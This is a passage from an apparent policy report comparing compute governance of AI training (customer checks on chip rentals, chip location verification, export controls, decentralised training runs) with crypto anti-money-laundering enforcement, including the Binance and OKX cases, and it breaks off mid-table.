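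Reinforcement learning has since made the task harder. A model generates many answers, a grading system scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers looks much like serving a chatbot's users, and it can run on different chips from those used to adjust the model. In May 2025 the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, after a reinforcement learning run on chips contributed by people in different parts of the world. A provider that hosted only the answer-generating part of such a run could easily mistake it for ordinary use of a finished model.

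A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues on verifying AI agreements concluded that governments could eventually check how developers use large clusters by combining security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and information from staff. But engineers still had to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. Some of it would let customers prove facts about their work without revealing code or data, so providers would rely less on guesses based on power use and traffic.

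### Checking where chips are

A register of clusters would be more reliable if officials could confirm that the chips were where their owners said. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Oslo messages a chip and receives the response 4 milliseconds later, the signal travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of Oslo. A response from a chip in Beijing, about 7,000 kilometres away, would take at least 70 milliseconds.

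The owner can delay an answer to make a chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The chip has to sign its answer with a secret key that nobody can copy. Otherwise, another computer near Oslo could answer for it. Cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays, so the method is better at confirming a country or region than a building.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location, partly from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The software can help honest data centres keep track of their chips, but smugglers could avoid the check by not installing it.

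Location checks would help find smuggled chips and catch an owner that lists chips it has already moved elsewhere. They do little about rental. The Dutch company's chips would pass every test in Norway while a developer in China was using them, which is the situation BIS wrote the 2026 rule to address.

### Names without a shared record

Compute regulators could get customers' names more easily than crypto investigators can, but the lack of a shared record would make it harder to trace a finished model back to the purchases of computing power behind it.

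Suppose an anonymous group publishes a dangerous model and a government wants to know who trained it. Investigators can count the model's parameters, or adjustable numbers, from the published file. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word, in the training data. If the model has 100 billion parameters and investigators guess that its developer used 15 trillion tokens, the run took about 9 × 10^24 operations (FLOP), or more than 6 million H100 chip-hours.

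With a register, officials could search for every customer group that had bought that much compute in the months before the model appeared. The list might include dozens of innocent companies, but it would be short enough to investigate.

Without a register, officials would have to approach cloud companies one by one, and some of the evidence might already be gone. FATF's standards require exchanges to keep customer and transaction records for at least five years, and transactions stay on the bitcoin ledger indefinitely. Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies typically keep records for as long as the law or their business requires. The companies have little commercial reason to store detailed measurements of power and network traffic after a customer has paid. A legal duty to keep billing and usage records for five years would cost much less than a register and raise fewer worries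 about trade secrets, but officials could use the records only after working out which companies to ask.

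## Purchases made outside licensed sellers

A duty to keep billing records helps investigators only if the developer rented its compute from a company that follows the rules. Crypto regulators lose track of customers who keep tokens in self-hosted wallets, use exchanges in weakly supervised countries, or trade through software with no acknowledged operator. Each of these has an equivalent in the compute market, though some equivalents are much larger than others.

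### Self-hosted wallets and developers that own their chips

When someone sends bitcoin directly from their own wallet to a friend's, no company has to identify either person or report suspicious activity. FATF calls this a structural gap in the anti-money-laundering system. Only 31 jurisdictions collect data on such transfers, so at least 27 of the 58 governments that rate them as high-risk do not. Those 27 or more may be right about the risk, but they can't tell whether stricter rules for exchanges are driving customers to private wallets.

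The equivalent for compute is a developer that trains on its own chips, as xAI did in the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. That run produced Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50 times the EU threshold. Because xAI used its own cluster in Memphis, a rule on rented compute would not have covered the run.

On the other hand, a cluster of that size is very hard to hide. Researchers track the construction of the biggest sites through satellite images and building permits, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* compares their power use to that of small cities. xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, had the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024. By June 2025 the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of 300,000. The chip supplier also knows its large customers, since an order for 100,000 chips requires long negotiations.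 A government that wanted a list of the owners of such clusters could get most of it from a few chip companies.

Smaller clusters are harder to notice. The 10,000 H100s in the illustrative 10^25 FLOP run need about 13 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. To find such clusters, a government could require owners of more than a set amount of computing power to register it, as President Biden's AI order did for the very largest clusters. The worldwide register that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would go further and track chips from the factory onwards. No crypto regulator could do the same for wallets, because anyone can create one in seconds without buying anything.

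A register of owners would need regular updates, because an owner can start selling its computing power to others. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user of the Colossus 1 data center, although SpaceX's AI division still owns it. An official who relied on a 2024 entry would think the chips were still training Grok.

### Exchanges and data centres abroad

An offshore exchange serves customers outside the country where it is based. According to FATF, some of these exchanges seek customers in countries where they have no licence, using social media, sponsored local events and referral commissions. Some also ask for less identification than licensed exchanges, which lose business because they follow the rules.

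FATF's standards don't require countries to license crypto firms located abroad, but 39 of the 114 jurisdictions in its survey license some of them as well as local firms. To decide whether a foreign firm needs a license, regulators commonly check whether it advertises to residents, opens accounts for them or takes payments through the local banking system. Some countries also want the firm to keep a senior compliance officer in the country with full access to customer data. If an exchange ignores the rules, the authorities can warn the public, ask app stores to remove its app, restrict its access to local banks or prosecute.

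Suppose India passed a similar law for compute, and the Indian developer from the earlier example rented 10,000 chips in a country without one. Removing an app would achieve nothing, and a test based on advertising wouldn't apply if the developer had contacted the data centre first. Regulators would do better to look at the payment, because an Indian bank could hardly overlook a $21 million transfer to a foreign data centre, whereas Ana's few hundred euros would be hard to pick out among millions of similar payments. The law would have to cover the developer's whole corporate group, or a foreign subsidiary could pay without any Indian bank noticing.

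Hardly any country requires compute providers to check their large customers, so most of the world's compute is currently in countries without such rules. Offshore crypto exchanges profit from differences between national rules. The first country to introduce strict checks on compute customers could create a similar difference, making every other country more attractive to developers who value secrecy.

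The United States would have the best chance of avoiding this, because it could apply its law to American companies' foreign sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a world total of 15.7 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that 29% of AI compute is held outside the five largest American owners, which would be about 4.5 million H100 equivalents. Many of those chips belong to other American companies or are in countries that cooperate with Washington. But the illustrative run would need only 0.2% of the 4.5 million, so a few uncooperative data centres could host it.

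### A coin that nobody could freeze

The Cambodian conglomerate Huione launched an "unfreezable" stablecoin after another issuer froze some of its money. It issued the coin on several public blockchains and one that it ran itself, which made the money harder to trace. According to FATF, at least $37 million of the $4 billion Huione laundered came from North Korean thefts.

FATF attributes the new coin directly to the freeze. The order of events supports this, although the company may also have had ordinary commercial reasons to issue its own stablecoin. The case is good evidence that strict rules can lead someone to offer a service outside them, but weaker evidence that many customers will switch, because FATF gives no figure for how many people used the coin.

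In October 2025 the US Treasury barred American banks from handling transactions for Huione. The ban makes it harder to turn the group's tokens into dollars, but it can't stop anyone from transferring them.

A data centre could try to attract customers in the same way, by promising never to report them or cut them off. This would appeal to banned developers, and it might also appeal to an honest company that feared its plans would leak from a government register. A compute law would create less of this demand if it required very little information from most customers and kept that information confidential.

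But a promise like that is much harder to keep for compute than for a stablecoin. Huione needed little more than software to replace a coin that other people could freeze. A data centre has to buy its chips and keep buying new ones to stay competitive.

### American control over chips

American companies design most of the world's best AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them. US export law applies even to chips made abroad if the factory uses certain American technology. The US government can therefore put pressure on a data centre in a country whose own government has no interest in customer checks. Crypto regulators have no comparable power, because no government can cut off a country's supply of bitcoin.

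The 2026 remote access rule uses this power against individual data centres by requiring a licence for chips that will serve Chinese customers. It also threatens whole countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it lists several possible consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips going there
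- a lower status in the American export-control system
- for the foreign companies or people involved, a place on the Entity List or a temporary ban on receiving exports

The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the five that already need a licence for most advanced chips because of the risk of diversion.

FATF can publicly list countries with weak anti-money-laundering rules, which may make banks wary of them, but it has no goods to withhold. Import restrictions would be much harsher, since they could hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI. That harshness may also make the threat of restrictions less credible. The United States has many other interests in countries such as Singapore and Brazil, and it would have to decide how much evasion a government could overlook before being considered tolerant of it.

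The White House and the Treasury were closely involved in the rule, which may add some weight to the threat. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that BIS didn't write.

A ban on new chips would leave a country's existing chips running, but they would gradually fall behind. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a site that held the record today and received no more chips would have about 30% of the new record holder's computing power after one year and 9% after two. It could still train a model using 10^25 FLOP, but its owner would find it increasingly hard to attract developers that wanted to compete at the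 frontier.

All of this depends on one government, that of the United States, which aims to keep advanced computing power from China. BIS could in principle require foreign data centres to identify all their large customers before receiving any chips. It has not done so, and other countries might object to an American agency holding a list of their AI developers.

### Chinese-made and smuggled chips

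A country that lost access to American chips could turn to Huawei, which makes Ascend AI chips in China. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses these chips and has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

That is far from the frontier but still a lot of compute. Colossus 2 must be larger than the June 2025 record holder, which had 300,000 H100 equivalents, so Horinger has at least 21,000. If its chips ran as efficiently as those in the illustrative run, Horinger could reach 10^25 FLOP in two weeks and 10^26 in about four and a half months. Chinese chips can't yet replace American ones for the biggest developers, but they are already good enough for runs that European and Californian law would cover.

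Horinger is in China, where Huawei's customers want more chips than the company can make, so few are likely to be left for other countries in the near future. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world might break American export law, because the chips probably involved American technology. A foreign data centre that chose them could also lose its chance to buy from Nvidia.

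The 2026 rule also tries to limit what Chinese designers can obtain from factories abroad. Factories must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is not on an approved or authorised list.

Smuggling is harder to measure, and BIS gives no total in the rule's summary. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for 14 clusters of 10,000 chips, but many smuggled chips probably end up in smaller groups because they arrive in separate shipments and include different models.

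The rule may make smuggling more profitable. A Chinese developer that could legally rent chips in Malaysia had less need to smuggle them. With that option closed or uncertain, the developer might pay more for chips already in China, where no American inspector can check them. It would then be using chips that BIS can't find instead of rented chips, which a provider can count and switch off. How often this happens will depend on how quickly BIS decides on licence applications and how many it approves.

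### Decentralised finance and chip marketplaces

Crypto regulators have achieved least in decentralised finance (DeFi). Of the 142 jurisdictions that answered FATF's questions about DeFi, 132 had found no service that its standards cover, and only 26 had assessed the risks. Forty-four jurisdictions, possibly including some of these, said their protective measures applied to DeFi, but only four required a licence, two had issued one and one had taken enforcement action.

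FATF's standards apply to a DeFi service if someone has control or sufficient influence over it, even if that person is hard to identify, but not if the service is truly decentralised. Many services have no registered company and serve customers everywhere, so a regulator may not know which country should investigate or whom to ask for records. The 132 negative answers are therefore poor evidence that such services are rare.

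Some online marketplaces let people rent out chips they own, and some of these accept or pay out crypto. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* describes Basilica, a compute platform the company runs on the Bittensor blockchain. If a company runs the marketplace and takes a share of each payment, a government can treat it like any other reseller and make it identify its customers. If only software matches buyers with sellers, the government has to work out who, if anyone, controls the marketplace, as it does with DeFi.

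Computing power is easier to regulate than crypto-assets in one respect. Every rented chip is in a building and belongs to somebody, whereas a decentralized finance (DeFi) service can exchange tokens without holding any equipment. A rule for cluster owners would therefore apply however they found their customers. It would miss people with only a few chips each, but they can offer little that a frontier developer needs, because their chips are scattered and have slow connections.

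Someone who wants to misuse a finished model may need only a few chips. FATF warns that criminals can download open-weight models, whose files are public, and run them on their own hardware, avoiding the safeguards of commercial AI services. A rule about large purchases of compute would not prevent this.

### Training over the internet

Scattered chips would matter more if people could combine them to train a large model. The usual method requires the chips to exchange updates after every batch of data, which is far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second.

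Newer methods need much less communication. Covenant-72B is the largest publicly documented example as of 2026, measured by training compute. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how it worked:

1. Each participant downloaded a copy of the model and trained it on its own share of the data for 30 steps.
2. The participant worked out how much the model's numbers had changed, kept only the largest changes and compressed them. This made the file more than 146 times smaller.
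3. Software tested a sample of the files to see whether they improved the model, and gave each participant a score. It marked down anyone whose changes helped no more on their own data than on other data, since that suggested copying.
4. Everyone downloaded the best files, averaged the changes and started again.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run without permission, but the requirement was steep, at eight Nvidia B200 chips per participant. The system rewarded useful work through the Bittensor blockchain. About 20 participants contributed at a time, according to the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, which compares the model to an ordinary one from 2023 or 2024. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model of similar size.

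Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.1% of Grok 4's training compute. The table uses the same rule of thumb to compare it with other training runs over the internet.

| Run | Chips | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
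| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 112 H100s | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Covenant-72B | About 160 B200s | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 computers, mostly with consumer chips | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.005% |
| Orion-100B | 48 older A100s | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 0.0001% |

Orion-100B has the most parameters, but Cruz explains in *Orion-100B* that the model's developers stopped after about two days because of the cost. They wanted to test the system rather than produce a useful model. Orion splits the model among the participants, so each needs only one chip. Pluralis-8B also splits the model, and *Agora* (2026) reports that the run was 63% as efficient as a normal H100 cluster over 40 days, while participants joined and left.

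None of these runs would trigger the thresholds discussed earlier. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold and half a percent of California's. Even if one customer had rented all 160 chips, their combined speed would have been about 5.8 million TPP, less than half the limit in the 2026 remote access rule. At the H100 prices used earlier, the run would have cost about $1 million. A regulator looking for frontier models therefore has little reason to worry about these runs yet.

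Training runs conducted over the internet grew in size about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen before 2030, because internet-based networks would struggle to gather enough chips and the leading companies can afford to build more efficient data centres.

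Decentralised runs could pass the legal thresholds much sooner than that. Another 20-fold increase from Covenant-72B would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would take a year at the past rate of growth. Growth may already have slowed, since nobody appears to have documented a larger run in the nine months after Covenant-72B. But at its peak, the volunteer network Folding@home, which simulated proteins for medical research, could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to pass the EU threshold.

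More participants also make the training less efficient. Going from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly projects that a network of 10,000 would need six times as many operations as a single cluster to get the same result. A decentralised run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore produce a weaker model than a run of the same size on a single cluster.

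If such runs reach the thresholds, checks on large purchases won't find them, because nobody makes a large purchase. Some participants may rent their eight chips from a licensed cloud company, for about $50 an hour at the prices Cruz gives, and look like any other small customer. A law could instead put the duty on the organiser, much as FATF looks for whoever controls a DeFi service. Covenant AI would have been easy to find, since it published its name, its methods and the finished model. It also relied on storage from Cloudflare, a large American internet company, to pass files between participants. An organiser that wanted to stay anonymous would be harder to identify, but it would still have to recruit strangers with expensive chips, which it could hardly do in secret.

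## Penalties, costs and measured results

Some crypto services have no acknowledged operator, but the most costly American cases were against large, well-known exchanges that broke the rules for years, including Binance and OKX.

### Binance

Binance opened in July 2017, and for the next four years a customer needed only an email address to get an account. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023) explains that such a customer could withdraw just under two bitcoin a day, at times worth more than $130,000. Binance began identifying all new customers in August 2021 but let existing ones trade without identification until May 2022. (Binance admitted the facts in its plea agreement with the Justice Department, and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's findings.)

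In August 2018 a contractor warned Binance that hackers with more than $130 million in stolen money seemed to be cashing out in amounts just below the two-bitcoin limit for email-only accounts. Binance kept these accounts for three more years.

Binance also made exceptions to its rules for its biggest customers. In 2019 its VIP customers brought in between two-thirds and three-quarters of its trading revenue, and in October 2020 a single American customer accounted for 12% of all trading. Binance had announced in 2019 that it would block Americans. But for the 22 most active American VIPs, managers planned to collect new documents that showed an offshore company. Staff told others to use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in another country. In late 2020 a senior manager told an employee to change American customers' country code to "unknown" in the company's database.

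Staff coaching customers through identity checks is a more worrying precedent for compute than the email-only accounts. Specialist clouds can depend on one or two customers, which may give their sales staff a reason to do the same, and better identity software wouldn't prevent it.

Binance never filed a suspicious activity report. It failed to report well over 100,000 suspicious transactions, according to the IRS, and its former chief compliance officer told staff that the chief executive's policy was not to report them.

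Binance pleaded guilty to federal charges in November 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* puts the penalty at $4.3 billion, made up of $2.5 billion in forfeiture and a $1.8 billion fine. FinCEN announced a penalty of $3.4 billion, but the two overlap because the Justice Department credited about $1.8 billion of its total to other agencies. Binance had made over $1.6 billion in profit from American users, so the $4.3 billion penalty was about 2.7 times that profit.

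Binance also had to leave the American market completely and accept two outside monitors, one reporting to the Justice Department for three years and the other to FinCEN for five. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty, resigned as chief executive and served four months in prison.

### What changed afterwards

The government later softened some of the punishment. In September 2025 prosecutors were discussing whether to end the Justice Department's monitoring of Binance early, according to Bloomberg's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025). The following month President Trump pardoned Zhao. The White House said the Biden administration had prosecuted Zhao as part of a "war on cryptocurrency" (Weiss, *Trump pardons Binance founder Changpeng Zhao*, 2025).

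By April 2026, it was not publicly clear whether Binance's monitors were still working. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to the Department of Justice and the Treasury to ask about them (Weiss, 2026, *Senator presses DOJ and Treasury over status of Binance monitors*). In May, after the Treasury had asked for records and staff interviews, Binance said it was cooperating with "the independent monitor" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange*). Binance still had a court-ordered monitor in September, according to *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026).

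The senator's letters followed reports that more than $1 billion had moved through Binance to wallets linked to Iran. Unchained dates these flows to between March 2024 and August 2025, after the guilty plea. Binance disputes the reports, and its chief executive said the company had found no sanctions violations. In September 2026 the Justice Department said companies had used Binance to send $1.5 billion in crypto to Iran (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto*).

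Federal prosecutors are investigating whether Binance knowingly allowed trades that broke sanctions. Binance says it has a zero-tolerance approach and cooperates fully (The Jerusalem Post's *Binance under US investigation for alleged Iran sanctions violations*). In October the head of the Justice Department's criminal division confirmed that the department was also reviewing whether Binance had kept to its 2023 settlement. FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026) notes that nobody had charged the company or its staff at that point, and that the inquiry could end without charges.

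In July, a change in Binance's policy on helping investigators frustrated police, according to PYMNTS's *Binance Law Enforcement Cooperation Policy Frustrates Police* (2026). International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (2026) reports that the company knew of some suspicious transactions before it dismissed the executive and referred its findings to the Justice Department.

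The case changed Binance's practices, since the company now identifies its customers. But it began doing so two years before the plea, perhaps because regulators in several countries were already pressing it. If the allegations about Iran are right, a record penalty and two monitors did not stop large transfers involving sanctioned parties.

### OKX

OKX officially banned American customers from 2017, but it let people trade without identification until about November 2022. Holders of older accounts could do so until at least early 2023, according to *OKX Pleads Guilty To Violating U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Customers of the "non-disclosure brokers" described earlier could do so until early 2024.

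Even when OKX asked for details, it didn't always verify them. In April 2023 an employee advised a potential American customer to choose the United Arab Emirates as their nationality and enter random digits as their identity number. The exchange handled more than $1 trillion in transactions for American customers, most of it for one firm. It also handled over $5 billion in suspicious transactions and criminal proceeds.

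In February 2025 OKX pleaded guilty to operating an unlicensed money transmitting business. It forfeited $420.3 million, paid a fine of $84.4 million and agreed to keep an outside compliance consultant until February 2027. The settlement included no money-laundering charges, as OKX's lawyer stressed (Claims Journal, 2025), but missing customer checks made it hard to know whose money OKX was moving.

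KuCoin, another large exchange, agreed to pay more than $297 million and leave the American market for at least two years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A peer-to-peer trading platform paid FinCEN $3.5 million after handling more than $500 million in suspicious transactions (Orrick's *FinCEN fines virtual currency platform $3.5M for BSA violations* (2025)). The penalty was about 0.7% of the suspicious total, compared with about 10% for OKX.

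Binance pleaded guilty more than six years after it opened, and OKX more than seven years after it did. Late penalties can still deter other exchanges, and the government can recover past profits. But a cloud company that broke the rules for six years could host more than 70 consecutive training runs like the illustrative 10^25 FLOP run.

### Penalties under export controls

American export law allows a civil penalty of about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Deliberate violations can also bring up to 20 years in prison. The best-known corporate penalties involve technology other than AI chips, and the people convicted in the main AI chip cases have been smugglers.

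| Case | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| ZTE, 2018 | The Chinese telecoms company broke the terms of an earlier settlement over sales to Iran | $1 billion, plus $400 million held in escrow |
| Seagate, 2023 | Sold hard drives to Huawei | $300 million |
| Cadence, 2025 | Sold chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | More than $140 million |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Sent chipmaking equipment to the Chinese company SMIC | About $252 million |
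| Hao Global, 2025 | Exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips | Guilty plea; officials seized over $50 million in chips and cash in the wider operation |

In March 2026 prosecutors also charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over servers worth about $2.5 billion. The prosecutors allege that the defendants set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. An inspection that only counts servers could miss such a substitution.

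The 2026 remote access rule applies its licence requirement to chips, so penalties could be much larger than the rent involved. The illustrative order of 10,000 H100s for one month earns a cloud company about $21.6 million. At $25,000 each, the chips cost $250 million, so a penalty of twice their value would be $500 million. Courts might object to basing the penalty for a one-month rental on the chips' full price.

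ZTE's case also shows how politics can weaken an export penalty. In April 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, which then halted its main operations. President Trump intervened, and ZTE was buying American parts again by July. A ban on buying chips would deter a data centre's owner more than a fine, but only if the owner believed the government would keep the ban in place.

### Did the rules change trading?

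Studies of crypto rules mostly measure prices and trading volume, because researchers can't observe crime directly.

In 2018, Raphael Auer and Stijn Claessens examined 151 regulatory news events. Crypto prices fell after news of bans or of treating tokens as securities, and fell less after news about anti-money-laundering measures. Traders therefore expected the rules to matter. But the study covered only a short period around each announcement, so it can't show whether anyone enforced the rules or whether criminals moved elsewhere.

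In a 2021 paper, Brian Feinstein and Kevin Werbach tested the common warning that strict rules drive traders abroad. They compared trading on exchanges around the world before and after major regulatory announcements and found almost no systematic effect. This suggests that a country can introduce licences without losing its market, but it may also mean that many announcements changed little in practice, or that the trading volume figures were too unreliable to reveal an effect.

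The figures were unreliable. *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) looked for fake trades on 29 exchanges, meaning trades in which the buyer and seller are secretly the same. The amounts in genuine trades tend to follow patterns, such as clustering at round numbers and starting with 1 more often than with 9. Trades on the three exchanges licensed in New York fitted these patterns. On the other 26, fake trades made up an estimated average of more than 70% of volume.

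This is some of the best evidence that regulated exchanges behave differently. However, honest exchanges may be more likely to apply for a licence, so the study can't prove that licensing made them honest. Fake volume is also a different problem from money laundering.

Identity checks did not ruin Binance, though the before-and-after comparison is rough. According to FinCEN, it handled about half of all spot trading on centralised exchanges in 2021 and roughly 60% in 2022, the year it finished removing unidentified accounts. Its total volume fell from $9.5 trillion to $5.2 trillion, but the whole market was shrinking. Binance also dropped fees on some bitcoin trades in 2022, which probably helped its share.

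ShapeShift, a smaller exchange, made identity checks compulsory in 2018. In 2021 it rebuilt its service to route trades through decentralised finance and stopped asking for identification. A cloud company couldn't avoid identity checks this way, because it would still own the chips.

Strict exchanges also send bitcoin to lax ones. *Crypto Currency Regulation and Law Enforcement Perspectives* (2021) reports that 59% of the bitcoin volume sent to exchanges went to "high-risk" ones, known for weak identity checks. These high-risk exchanges received about 24% of the volume sent from American exchanges and 69% of the volume sent from Russian ones. National rules may explain part of that difference, though Russian and American customers differ in many other ways.

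### How much illicit money remains

In early 2026, the tracing company Chainalysis estimated that illicit addresses had received at least $154 billion in 2025. TRM Labs, another tracing company, estimated $158 billion. Chainalysis put the illicit share below 1% of all crypto transactions, and TRM put it at 1.2% of the volume it could attribute. Chainalysis estimated money laundering alone at $82 billion.

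These totals depend heavily on what counts as illicit. For example, a payment between two Russian companies may break American sanctions without breaking Russian law. Most of the increase from 2024 came from sanctioned organisations, above all through a Russian rouble-backed token that moved more than $93 billion in its first year. Without that token, Chainalysis's total would probably have been close to the previous year's.

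Estimates of illicit crypto transactions rise as analysts identify more addresses. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $40.9 billion, but the growth rate in its 2026 report implies about $59 billion. A regulator that compared the latest year's figure with a revised figure for an earlier year could therefore see a fall that later revisions erase. The totals also leave out most proceeds of ordinary crime that are later converted into crypto.

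In 2019, Sean Foley, Jonathan Karlsen and Tālis Putniņš published a far higher academic estimate, that 46% of bitcoin transactions involved illegal activity. They started with known criminal users and inferred who else was involved from trading networks and behaviour, while the tracing companies mostly count addresses they have already linked to crime. The study also covered bitcoin only up to 2017, when drug markets made up more of its use.

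None of these figures can show what would have happened without AML rules. Illicit volume grew while more countries adopted the rules, but the crypto market grew too.

### The dispute over anti-money-laundering rules

Banks have followed AML rules for much longer than exchanges have, and researchers still disagree about whether the rules work. In a 2020 paper, Ronald Pol argued that the rules have almost no effect on criminal finances. Criminals make about $3 trillion a year, by the estimates Pol used, and authorities recover about $3 billion of it, or 0.1%. Pol put the cost of compliance at around $300 billion, a hundred times what the authorities recover.

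All three numbers are rough, and the $3 trillion is the least certain. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday had argued two years earlier that nobody had the data to evaluate the system properly. The amount of money recovered also doesn't measure deterrence. If checks persuade a corrupt official not to take a bribe, the rules have worked even though the authorities recover nothing.

There is some evidence that the rules affect criminals' behaviour. Pablo Slutzky, Mauricio Villamizar-Villegas and Tomas Williams found that after Colombia tightened its bank rules, deposits fell in areas with a lot of drug trafficking, which suggests that traffickers took their money out of banks. But the banks that lost these deposits then lent less in other areas, which hurt honest small businesses.

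The value of suspicious transaction reports is also in dispute. Europol found in 2017 that European authorities investigated only about 10% of them further. In a 2018 survey of 19 American banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for banks, law enforcement followed up with the median bank on 4% of its reports. But the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2020 that about 72% of the investigators it surveyed at six federal agencies had used reports filed under AML law in their work between 2015 and 2018.

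These findings are compatible, because investigators can search old reports without telling the bank that filed them. One report among thousands may identify a suspect years later. American firms file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, so most will never help an investigation.

Crypto can produce much larger recoveries than Pol estimated. In October 2025 American prosecutors sought forfeiture of about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth $15 billion, which they linked to scam compounds in Cambodia. That is five times Pol's estimate of what the whole world recovers in a year. But this was one case, and the coins were in self-hosted wallets, so it is weak evidence about whether checks at exchanges work.

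### What compliance costs

A 2023 study for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, estimated that fighting financial crime costs financial firms worldwide $206 billion a year. Binance said it spent $213 million on compliance in 2023, or a little over a dollar per registered user. Such spending buys software and large teams of analysts, but it doesn't guarantee careful checks. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, was licensed in New York but had a backlog of more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts by late 2021. In January 2023 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance.

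For compute, 1,000 in-depth checks a year at the earlier estimate of $5,000 each would cost $5 million, about a quarter of the price of the illustrative training run. Providers would also bear the costs of record-keeping, legal advice and delayed or lost sales.

Some honest customers can't pass an identity check because they have no official identity document. The World Bank estimates that around 800 million people lack one. Companies that rent thousands of chips have documents, but a cautious provider might still turn away a start-up with Chinese engineers because refusing is cheaper than investigating.

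Identity checks also create records that criminals can steal. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy data on nearly 70,000 customers, including home addresses and images of identity documents. The thieves used the data to impersonate Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their crypto. Coinbase expected the incident to cost it between $180 million and $400 million. A compute scheme that checked only large purchases would hold documents on hundreds or thousands of companies instead of millions of people.

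Fixed costs are hardest on small firms. The exchange Bitstamp said its application for a New York licence in 2015 cost about $100,000, and at least ten crypto companies stopped serving the state that summer. South Korea required exchanges that wanted to offer trading in won to find a partner bank by September 2021. Only four did so in time, and the largest, Upbit, has had most of the market since. Customers may be safer with four well-supervised exchanges, but they have less choice.

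Governments sometimes decide that a recordkeeping rule would cost too much. In November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border payments and to apply the requirement to crypto (Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

### Objections to checks on cloud customers

The trade association i2Coalition raised many of the same concerns about the draft American rule of January 2024. Cloud companies had also been telling the Commerce Department since 2021 that hackers would use stolen or false identities and that honest foreign customers would move to providers elsewhere.

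The draft offered an exemption to providers that ran an approved programme for detecting abuse. This is a sensible alternative to identity checks, because a hacker's behaviour reveals more than a false name. But Amazon could set up such a programme much more easily than a small web host, so the exemption might have helped the largest companies most.

Civil-liberties advocates worry about the loss of anonymity. For example, a dissident who rents a small server for a website may be in danger if a company keeps a copy of their passport. This is a strong objection to a rule with no minimum purchase, but it is much weaker if the rule covers only customers spending millions of dollars on AI chips, because there is no tradition of renting 10,000 GPUs anonymously.

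### Who would enforce the rules

BIS is small for an agency with worldwide duties. The staff figures below are approximate and date from between 2023 and 2025.

| Agency | Staff | Main job |
|---|---|---|
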